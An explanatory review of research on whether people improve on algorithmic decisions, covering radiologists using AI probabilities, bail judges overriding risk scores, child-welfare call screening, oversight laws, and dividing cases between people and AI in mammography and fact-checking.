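An average effect of zero can result from large gains for some radiologists and large losses for others. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 48% of radiologists improved on the two main findings. If a hospital could tell in advance who would benefit, it could give the AI only to them.

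Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which radiologists AI helps. They studied 140 radiologists from the same experiment and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. After an adjustment for luck, the half who gained more from the AI reduced their error by 0.47 points on average, and the other half increased theirs by 0.36. These changes are small because most of the findings are rare and easy to rule out. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

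Yu and colleagues could not tell the two halves apart using three obvious characteristics: years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists expected to gain more based on these characteristics improved by 0.07 points, while the others improved by 0.09.

The apparent link between radiologists' skill and their improvement with AI came largely from measuring both on the same cases. Skill had seemed a more promising predictor because weaker radiologists have more to gain, and in a simple comparison, those with larger unaided errors did improve more with AI. That relationship was highly significant. But a radiologist who has a bad day on a set of unaided cases gets a poor score for skill and will probably do better on the same cases next time, with or without AI, so the improvement looks like a benefit of the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured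 skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer significant.

The AI's accuracy did matter. Radiologists improved more when its probability was close to the experts' answer, and inaccurate probabilities made them worse, both across all findings combined and on about half of the findings individually. A hospital can't use this to choose which cases to show radiologists with the AI's probabilities, because it doesn't know in advance which ones the AI will get wrong.

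Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a better predictor in the same data by adding self-knowledge to skill. He used all 227 radiologists and turned their probabilities into yes-or-no answers. He measured self-knowledge by comparing each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and 92% confident has better self-knowledge than one who is equally accurate but 98% confident.

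Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with better self-knowledge gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. Among those with similar self-knowledge, the less accurate gained more, by about 0.7 points. This makes sense if using advice well requires knowing when one's own judgment is unreliable. The evidence isn't yet strong enough to guide a hospital, because neither relationship was significant in a subsample meant to match Yu and colleagues' 140 radiologists, and another common measure of self-knowledge gave a weaker result.

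Martin also reports that average accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. But the experts counted so few of the 15 findings as present that calling every one absent would have been right roughly 94% of the time. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare findings, which is a reason to prefer the AUC or the error in the probabilities.

### If the experts are the wrong yardstick

Agarwal and colleagues treated the average opinion of five experienced specialists as the truth, although all five can be wrong about the same case. They had little choice, because many chest findings have no definitive test and later medical records would give a biased sample. Doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients already suspected of having a problem. The US Food and Drug Administration often relies on similar expert panels when it evaluates medical AI.

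The researchers repeated the analysis with other standards. In two of these, the other participants' unaided estimates took the place of the Mount Sinai panel:

| Standard | Share of radiologists the AI beat | Effect of AI on error | Effect of history on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 78% | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Only cases where the experts' view was clear | 61% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
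| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 | +0.3 |

AI help didn't reduce the error in any row. It did reduce it by 0.6 points when the researchers used the experts' average probability without rounding it to "present" or "absent". So the radiologists didn't gain much from the AI whichever standard the researchers used.

Whether the AI outperformed the radiologists depends on the standard used to judge them. Compared with the other participants' consensus, the AI was about as good as an average radiologist. The experiment shows people making worse decisions than a better AI only if the Mount Sinai panel is the standard. The panel is probably the better judge, since its members are specialists and the participants' consensus may include mistakes that most of them shared. Using unaided participants as the standard also makes the AI's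 influence look harmful almost automatically, because a radiologist who moves toward the AI's assessment often moves away from those of colleagues who couldn't see it.

The benefit of the clinical history calls for the same caution, because the experts had read the history too, so participants who read it were more likely to reach the experts' view. The benefit disappeared when the standard came from people who had seen only the X-ray, and it was too small to be significant in cases where the experts' view was clear. Radiologists plausibly have useful information that the AI lacks, but this experiment is only weak evidence of that.

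### A classifier from 2019

CheXpert is old for an AI system, and a newer one would probably be right more often and uncertain less often. Since the harm came from uncertain and inaccurate probabilities, a better classifier should cause less of it. The team still might not do better than the AI alone, because the AI would have improved too.

A newer system might also read the doctor's notes and the laboratory results. This would make the AI more accurate, but radiologists read those records too, so more of its evidence would overlap with theirs. It is hard to predict whether assisted radiologists would do better as a result.

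Studies of other systems have also found little benefit. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for a three-dimensional form of mammography, reports that AI help did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists named the right diagnosis among their top three in 181 of 240 readings without an AI assistant and in 188 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That study was done in 2023, so it doesn't show how radiologists would do with a current model. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for generative AI, which can do more than supply a list of probabilities.

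### Old scans and living patients

Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that the radiologists didn't try less hard than they would at work, even though they knew that the records were old and that nobody's treatment depended on their answers. The participants and the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays as part of the patients' care each disagreed with the expert panel on about 19% of the main findings. Offering some participants a chance to win $120 for accuracy also made no detectable difference.

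Experience with an AI is harder to reproduce in an experiment, and a radiologist who uses the same one every day may learn which of its answers to doubt. The radiologists in the experiment showed no sign of such learning, as the AI's effect was about the same in all four sessions of the second design. But each session covered only 60 patients, and the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities for half of them.

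In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an approved AI that looks for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans of real patients. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results, and others hardly any.

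So radiologists do change how they use an AI over a much longer period than an experiment can cover, but it is less clear that they get better at using it. Accepting more of the embolisms the AI flagged was an improvement if the ones they had been rejecting were mostly real, but if many were false alarms, the radiologists may have stopped catching the AI's mistakes. Patients' mortality did not change, and the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled while the time per scan stayed stable.

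Radiologists also overrode the AI in the other direction, diagnosing an embolism that it had not flagged. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that there was no embolism. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but others may have been correct, because treatment can dissolve a clot between scans. The second scan can't show which diagnoses were wrong.

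## Judges overriding risk scores

It is hard to know whether judges improve on the risk scores that courts give them, because nobody finds out how a defendant jailed before trial would have behaved if released. Economists who found a way around this problem in one large American city estimate that nine judges in ten did worse than the score. A randomized trial in Wisconsin seems to suggest the opposite, but much of the conflict comes from how the two studies count mistakes.

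### Bail in a large city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a mid-Atlantic city. Under the law, bail judges there should release most defendants and may consider only facts about a defendant that bear on the risk of *pretrial misconduct*, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends.

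For each case, the judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The scores come from a simple points system based on age, criminal record and current charges. A defendant who gets a 6 for new arrest also gets a recommendation to detain, which happened in about 16% of cases. The report also includes information the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any concerns a pretrial officer has noted. Judges usually decide from this report, before a hearing that generally lasts less than five minutes.

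The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. They still took some account of its recommendations, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain.

An override of this kind isn't necessarily a mistake. A judge who thinks the algorithm would jail too many people may release more of them while still accepting its ranking of who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare her choices with releasing the 80 who have the lowest scores. At a fixed release rate, each defendant she releases against the algorithm's ranking takes the place of one she jails against it. The swap reduces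 misconduct only if the defendant she releases is the safer of the two.

Under the judges' decisions, misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm (standard error 0.5). An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% estimate in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

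### How the jailed defendants would have behaved

Scoring the algorithm requires knowing how every defendant it would have released would have behaved, including those a judge jailed. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, and it could have made the study uninformative. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that none or all of the jailed defendants would have behaved well.

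Angelova and colleagues narrowed this down by using the element of chance in how cases are assigned. Each case goes to a judge who is on shift, so judges who work at similar times see a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release just over 70% of defendants, and others release more than 95%.

Suppose that judges who release 80% of their defendants see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and that judges who release 90% see it in 13%. A line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate if all defendants were released, including those who were jailed. The researchers drew such a line for all defendants, then for those below each of a range of risk scores. Together, these lines give an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm chose whom to release, at different release rates.

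The method depends on the line continuing in the same direction beyond the most lenient judges. As a check, the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge for each score and assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Their estimates also allow a comparison with releasing everybody:

| Who goes free | Share released | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 defendants |
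|---|---|---|---|
| Those the judges released | 83% | 15.9% | 13.2 |
| Those the algorithm recommended releasing | 84.5% | 13.8% | 11.7 |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% | 14.7 |

Angelova and colleagues point out that the misconduct rate would fall if the court released every defendant. But the last column shows that total misconduct would rise, because more people would be free to commit it. Following the algorithm's recommendations would reduce both the rate and the total.

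The table also implies that the 17 defendants in every 100 whom the judges jailed would account for only 1.5 of the 14.7 cases of misconduct. That is a rate of about 9%, well below the rate for the people the judges released. This estimate is imprecise because the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the rate among jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than chance (the 69% has a standard error of 14 points).

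The judges may have had goals other than a low overall misconduct rate, but neither concern about violence nor concern for racial fairness seems to explain why they did worse than the algorithm. A judge who cares mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates in return for fewer assaults, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only new violent crime. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm in how often they released equally risky defendants, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. A judge might still release a man so that he can keep his job, although the law doesn't let her consider that and these measures of performance don't include it.

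### The judges who did better

An estimated 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify exactly which ones did, so Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into two groups. Their "high-skill" group consists of every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so it probably includes some who did worse. The group's misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

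Some of that contrast must be luck, since the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to compare them. But performance did persist. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in the second half.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, in similar parts of the risk scale, and gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm already used. The two groups were also similar in years of experience, gender, race, party and whether they had a law degree. The only characteristic that distinguished them was a past in law enforcement. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

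The better and weaker judges differed in how they used the other information about defendants. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although this did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

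The weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score. To set bail well, a judge has to guess what a defendant can pay, and the report doesn't include the defendant's finances. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim. If these conditions prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage comes from changing defendants' behavior rather than predicting it better. The algorithm could then match them only if the court imposed the same conditions on defendants released under the algorithm.

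News of a violent crime also affected the two groups of judges differently. Angelova and colleagues looked at what happened after a judge handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the arrest revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people they still released did not detectably fall.

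Judges mostly decided from the written report, so much of the useful extra information was already on paper. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding it to the algorithm's inputs. They also tried a more sophisticated machine-learning model that used only the original inputs, and 95% of judges did worse than this model.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a randomized trial to compare a judge alone, a judge with a risk score and the score alone. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the court must either require cash bail or accept a *signature bond*, which lets the defendant go without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment scores the defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly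 chose the cases in which the judge saw this information. A single judge held all the hearings they analyzed, according to The Good Men Project.

In the 1,891 cases, the judge and the recommendation lined up as follows:

| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Score cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
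| Score signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score reduced disagreement from 30% of cases to under 25%, but the judge's decisions became no more accurate. The judge also set cash bail about as often as before, in roughly a quarter of cases.

This design deals with selective outcomes because chance decided which cases came with a score, so the cases with and without one contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 80 in every 100, and the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of those 80 without the score and 63 with it. The number who wrongly face cash bail then falls from 20 to 17. The fall would still be 3 if the total were 75 or 85 instead of 80, so the researchers don't need to know the total.

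No case in the trial followed the score automatically, so the score's own error rate is harder to measure. If the judge required cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. These cases are few enough that Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate useful upper and lower limits on the error rate. They found that the score alone wrongly recommended cash bail much more often than the judge did and had a significantly higher overall error rate for new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also made decisions less accurate.

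The score here was stricter than the judge, which could explain why this result looks like the opposite of the one from the mid-Atlantic city. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and new violent crime followed in only 5%. Even if it had flagged all of those violent defendants, it would have been wrong in the other 31% of cases. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases. If none of those defendants would have been violent, and every violent defendant had been released without it, the judge would have been wrong in about 30%. A judge with no ability to predict violence could therefore have made fewer errors than a stricter score that ranked defendants perfectly. Giving everyone a signature bond would have been wrong in only about 5% of cases.

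Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, which shows whether the judges or the algorithm better distinguished risky defendants from safe ones. The Wisconsin comparison shows what would happen if the county adopted the recommendations unchanged and counted an unnecessary cash bail as being as bad as a violent crime. A county that wanted to use the score without a judge could make the formula more lenient, but the trial's main comparison doesn't show how well that would work.

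Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration of the method on interim data. The trial also included only one judge, who might have ranked among the better 10% in the other city, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

### Child-welfare workers and miscalculated scores

People should be most useful when an algorithm is wrong for a reason they can see. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) used a technical fault to test this. It studied workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families a social worker should visit. The workers saw a risk score for each call, but the software had miscalculated some of the inputs, so the score shown was sometimes too low or too high.

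The call workers were good at spotting when a family's displayed score was too low, and they were more likely to send someone to visit those families. Their choices look sound, because among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose true score was higher.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes this partly to the workers' access to the records behind the score. The software had a family's history with child-welfare services wrong, but the workers could look up the correct history. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, a worker who sees several earlier reports not reflected in the score has strong evidence against it, while a bail judge with a hunch about an out-of-state address has almost none.

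Decisions about whom to visit also seem to have improved after the tool arrived:

| Result of the visit | Before the tool | After |
|---|---|---|
| New case opened | 18% | 21% |
| Connected to a case already open | 19% | 23% |
| No services | 63% | 56% |

Other things may have changed over the same period, so the tool may not be the cause. The figures are also affected by selective outcomes, because they include only families that someone visited and leave out any calls the workers wrongly dismissed. The decision to open a case is also a social worker's judgment, which may be mistaken. The study is good evidence that people can catch a faulty score when they have the correct data, but it doesn't show that they would improve on a score that worked properly.

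### Why people reject good advice

Forecasters often choose a person over a more accurate statistical algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants whether to tie their reward to an algorithm's future predictions or to a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. The paper attributes this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

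Anyone who works with an AI every day will soon see it make a mistake. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one error in its first ten answers. If the user then starts ignoring it, 90% of the answers she ignores will be right.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, though they note that earlier results were mixed. People relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's advice about an operation more often than a computer's. Research on logic problems found the opposite.

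The two views conflict less than their titles suggest. Someone can prefer an algorithm to a stranger's opinion, give up on it after seeing it fail, and trust her own opinion more than either. Bail judges are in the position least favorable to the algorithm, because they have seen people it rated as safe get arrested again and they are weighing it against their own judgment. The radiologists who showed automation neglect were also weighing an AI against their own judgment.

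Seeing outcomes only for released defendants may mislead judges as well as researchers. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone may well hear about it if that person then commits a crime, but if she overrides the recommendation and jails someone who would have behaved perfectly, she never finds out. After a few years, she could know of several mistakes by the algorithm and none of her own in jailing people it recommended releasing. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. That might teach judges which facts matter, but it would not correct this imbalance and might make it worse.

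Judges also have to think about blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, since it's easier to defend releasing someone who later commits a crime if the official tool advised it. On this account, a judge may reject a recommendation she believes is right because following it would be risky for her, and telling her how accurate the algorithm is wouldn't change that.

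Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the pressure of an election made judges follow the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions.

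Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The overall effect can be modest even if the effect in marginal cases is large, because most cases aren't marginal.

### Laws that rely on people to override

Many governments respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require this for systems the law classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and they should watch for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. The article contains no corresponding warning about rejecting correct output.

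The omission makes sense if the main fear is that people will rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. But the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had all the power such a rule requires. They could overrule the algorithm for any reason. They overruled it in nearly a fifth of cases, and most of the judges made the results worse by doing so. A warning that covers only automation bias could encourage more overrides. That would help the child-welfare workers when a score is faulty, but it would do harm in a court where the score is better than the judge.

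Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 oversight policies and thinks they rest on an untested assumption. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people seem unable to provide the oversight these policies require. One practical reason is lack of time. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, and a bail hearing can last under five minutes. If Green is right, a government that adopts a poor algorithm and adds a human reviewer has less protection than it appears to.

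His criticism is strongest where the reviewer sees only what the algorithm saw and has a few minutes to decide whether to disagree. The child-welfare study is an exception, because the workers had better information than the software and caught some of its errors. Angelova and colleagues similarly conclude from the better judges in their study that no single oversight policy is right everywhere, because a policy's effect depends on the people who apply it.

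A law could require agencies to measure that effect. An agency would have to record what the algorithm recommended, what the official decided and what happened next. A court would also need a way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, such as random assignment of cases or of scores. Counting overrides isn't enough, because in the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

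## Dividing cases between people and AI

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the algorithm's recommendation in every case and could overrule it. A court, hospital or company could instead choose in advance which cases the AI decides alone and which go to a person. Researchers call this *delegation*. Because no person reviews the cases the AI decides, delegation prevents correct overrides in those cases as well as mistaken ones.

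Suppose the AI settles some cases and people decide the rest. Only the cases that go to people can then raise or lower the total:

**team accuracy − AI accuracy = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)**

If an AI gets 60% of a difficult fifth of the cases right and people get 70% of them right, giving those cases to people and the rest to the AI raises overall accuracy by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points over the AI alone. People can therefore help even if they are much worse than the AI overall. The hard part is identifying the cases where people are better before anyone knows the right answers.

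### When a radiologist is worth the time

Agarwal and colleagues calculated such a rule from their experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI's probability for a finding determines who decides about it: the AI, the radiologist, or the radiologist with the AI's help. At each probability, the rule picks the option with the lowest total cost:

**total cost = dollar cost of a missed finding × expected mistakes + cost of the radiologist's time**

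Mistakes are measured in missed findings, and a false alarm counts as about half a missed finding. A radiologist, with or without the AI's help, costs $10 per patient, roughly what the researchers paid. The AI alone costs nothing.

Suppose that at some probability the AI makes 15 units of mistakes per 100 cases and an unaided radiologist makes 12. Calling the radiologist avoids 0.03 units per case, so the $10 is worth spending if a missed finding costs more than about $333. If a missed finding cost only $100, the radiologist would have to avoid at least 0.1 units per case, more than three times as many.

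These are the results for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs:

| Cost of a missed finding | Radiologists as they really behaved | Radiologists who combined the evidence perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | AI decides almost every case | AI decides almost every case |
| Very high | AI 49%, radiologist 51% (mostly without AI) | AI 21%, radiologist with AI 79% |

The right-hand figures in the last row are for a cost of $10,000. A missed pneumonia surely costs more than $100, so the last row is more relevant.

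Few real cases go to a radiologist with AI help because either the AI alone or an unaided radiologist usually did better than the two together. The right-hand column assumes radiologists who combine the evidence perfectly. Seeing the AI's probability would not make them less accurate, so every case that needs a radiologist goes to one with AI help.

An unaided radiologist took 2.8 minutes per patient and made about 12.4 units of mistakes per 100 cases. Dividing cases between the radiologist and the AI to minimize mistakes would lower that figure and save $4.90 of the radiologist's time per patient.

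The saving may be smaller in a hospital, because the calculation covers only one finding at a time. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for an opacity has to be paid even if the AI could have judged the heart without help. If two unrelated findings each needed a radiologist in 51% of patients, 76% of patients would need a radiologist for at least one of them.

Delegation also changes which cases people see. A radiologist who knows that the AI has already handled the easy X-rays may expect more disease in the rest and judge them differently. The estimates of her accuracy, however, come from an ordinary mix of patients. Agarwal and colleagues mention this problem and leave it to later work. Nobody in their experiment worked under the delegation rule, so its benefits have only been calculated.

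### Separate roles in radiology

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and Eric Topol of Scripps Research made a broader proposal in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. As Carey, in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, reports, they dispute the common view that radiologists should work "with" AI. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their three models:

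| Model | The AI's job | The radiologist's job |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Prepare the background from the patient's records | Interpret the scan |
| Doctor first | Draft the report and suggest follow-up | Start the diagnosis |
| Case allocation | Decide some cases alone | Decide other cases, alone or with AI |

Of the three models, only case allocation leaves some of the AI's diagnoses unreviewed. The other two divide the steps of the work. By contrast, in the AI-first and AI-second workflows that Everett and colleagues tested, the doctor and GPT-4 answered the same questions.

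The argument for separating roles depends on people and AI making different mistakes. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) says that people often err because they are tired or distracted, while an AI often errs because it lacks context or is given cases unlike its training data. That is plausible, but the errors partly overlap, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

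Case allocation also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake. If the AI alone clears a scan and the patient has cancer, no radiologist has misread the scan. The company built the AI, but the hospital chose which scans it could clear. Rajpurkar and Topol list liability concerns among the reasons hospitals have been slow to adopt AI. They suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use, with the Food and Drug Administration still overseeing safety. Certification could show that a hospital chose a sound system, but a law or contract would still have to establish who compensates the patient.

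Radiologists might also lose skills they rarely use, and a trainee who seldom reads a normal scan may not learn what one looks like. RSNA gives the example of a trauma center that uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and switches to doctor-first when teaching residents. Switching could help trainees keep practicing but would save less time. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test these arrangements in pilot programs before relying on them.

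### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

Breast screening is a good place to try case allocation because most scans are normal and radiologists are scarce. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

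The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026. Their main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The detection figures in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel:

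| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". The group screened with AI support did have fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but chance could easily produce that difference, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The trial met that goal because the upper limit was an 18% increase, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

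AI-supported screening found a significantly larger share of cancers (p = 0.031), mostly because it detected 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the women's next screening rounds would help show whether the extra detections benefit them.

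The reduction in workload is clearer. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms were each read by only one radiologist. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44% the trial reported.

MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI or made its results worse. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, with the AI's marks available, and the AI decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The researchers introduced this triage and the marks together. Sending fewer mammograms to a second radiologist seems unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the marks, or the extra attention radiologists give to mammograms with high scores, probably explain the additional detections.

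#### Other ways to divide the reading

Other programs report similar gains. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. After Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, and radiologists' reading workload fell by a third. Neither study was randomized, so other differences may explain part of these gains. The figures are also for radiologists using AI, not for the AI alone.

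In a *decision-referral* design, the AI decides the clear cases and refers the uncertain ones to radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pools such designs with trials like MASAI and with designs where the AI screens out low-risk mammograms. Overall, screening with these designs found about as many cancers as standard reading (ratio 1.02, interval 0.98 to 1.07) and recalled 11% fewer women for further tests.

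Each study set its threshold to keep the program's usual sensitivity, so the steady detection rate in the pooled result shows only that researchers can find such a threshold. A threshold chosen at one hospital may not work at another, or at the same hospital after it buys new scanners or starts inviting younger women.

An AI can also replace one of the two radiologists as an independent reader. In the meta-analysis, this left detection about the same, but its effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The extreme results came from studies that recalled a woman if either the AI or the radiologist flagged her mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a group discussion even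 when neither radiologist had flagged it. Separate readings let researchers evaluate the AI alone on the same women, though they learn whether it was right mainly for women who have further tests.

Most direct evidence about the AI alone comes from other sets of scans. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one system alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine datasets. But when researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of ordinary screening patients, it performed about as well as the radiologists. If that also holds for MASAI's AI, having radiologists review its results may have risked little accuracy.

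### Checking facts in an AI's answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured the scores of people alone, the AI alone, and the two with the cases divided between them. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they study *amplified oversight*, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, even systems that outperform people. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. Labels from careful human raters served as the right answers.

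The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the most common verdict became its final one. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, so 45 out of 50 meant 90%. The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. They could search the web but didn't see the AI's work.

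The rule accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of about five people:

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% | – |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Divided by AI confidence | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People beat the AI by 10.8 points on the 280 sentences, which are 14.6% of the total, so the overall gain was 1.6 points (14.6% of 10.8). People were clearly worse than the AI overall, but they improved on its results because they judged only the sentences where it was weak.

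Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, which makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

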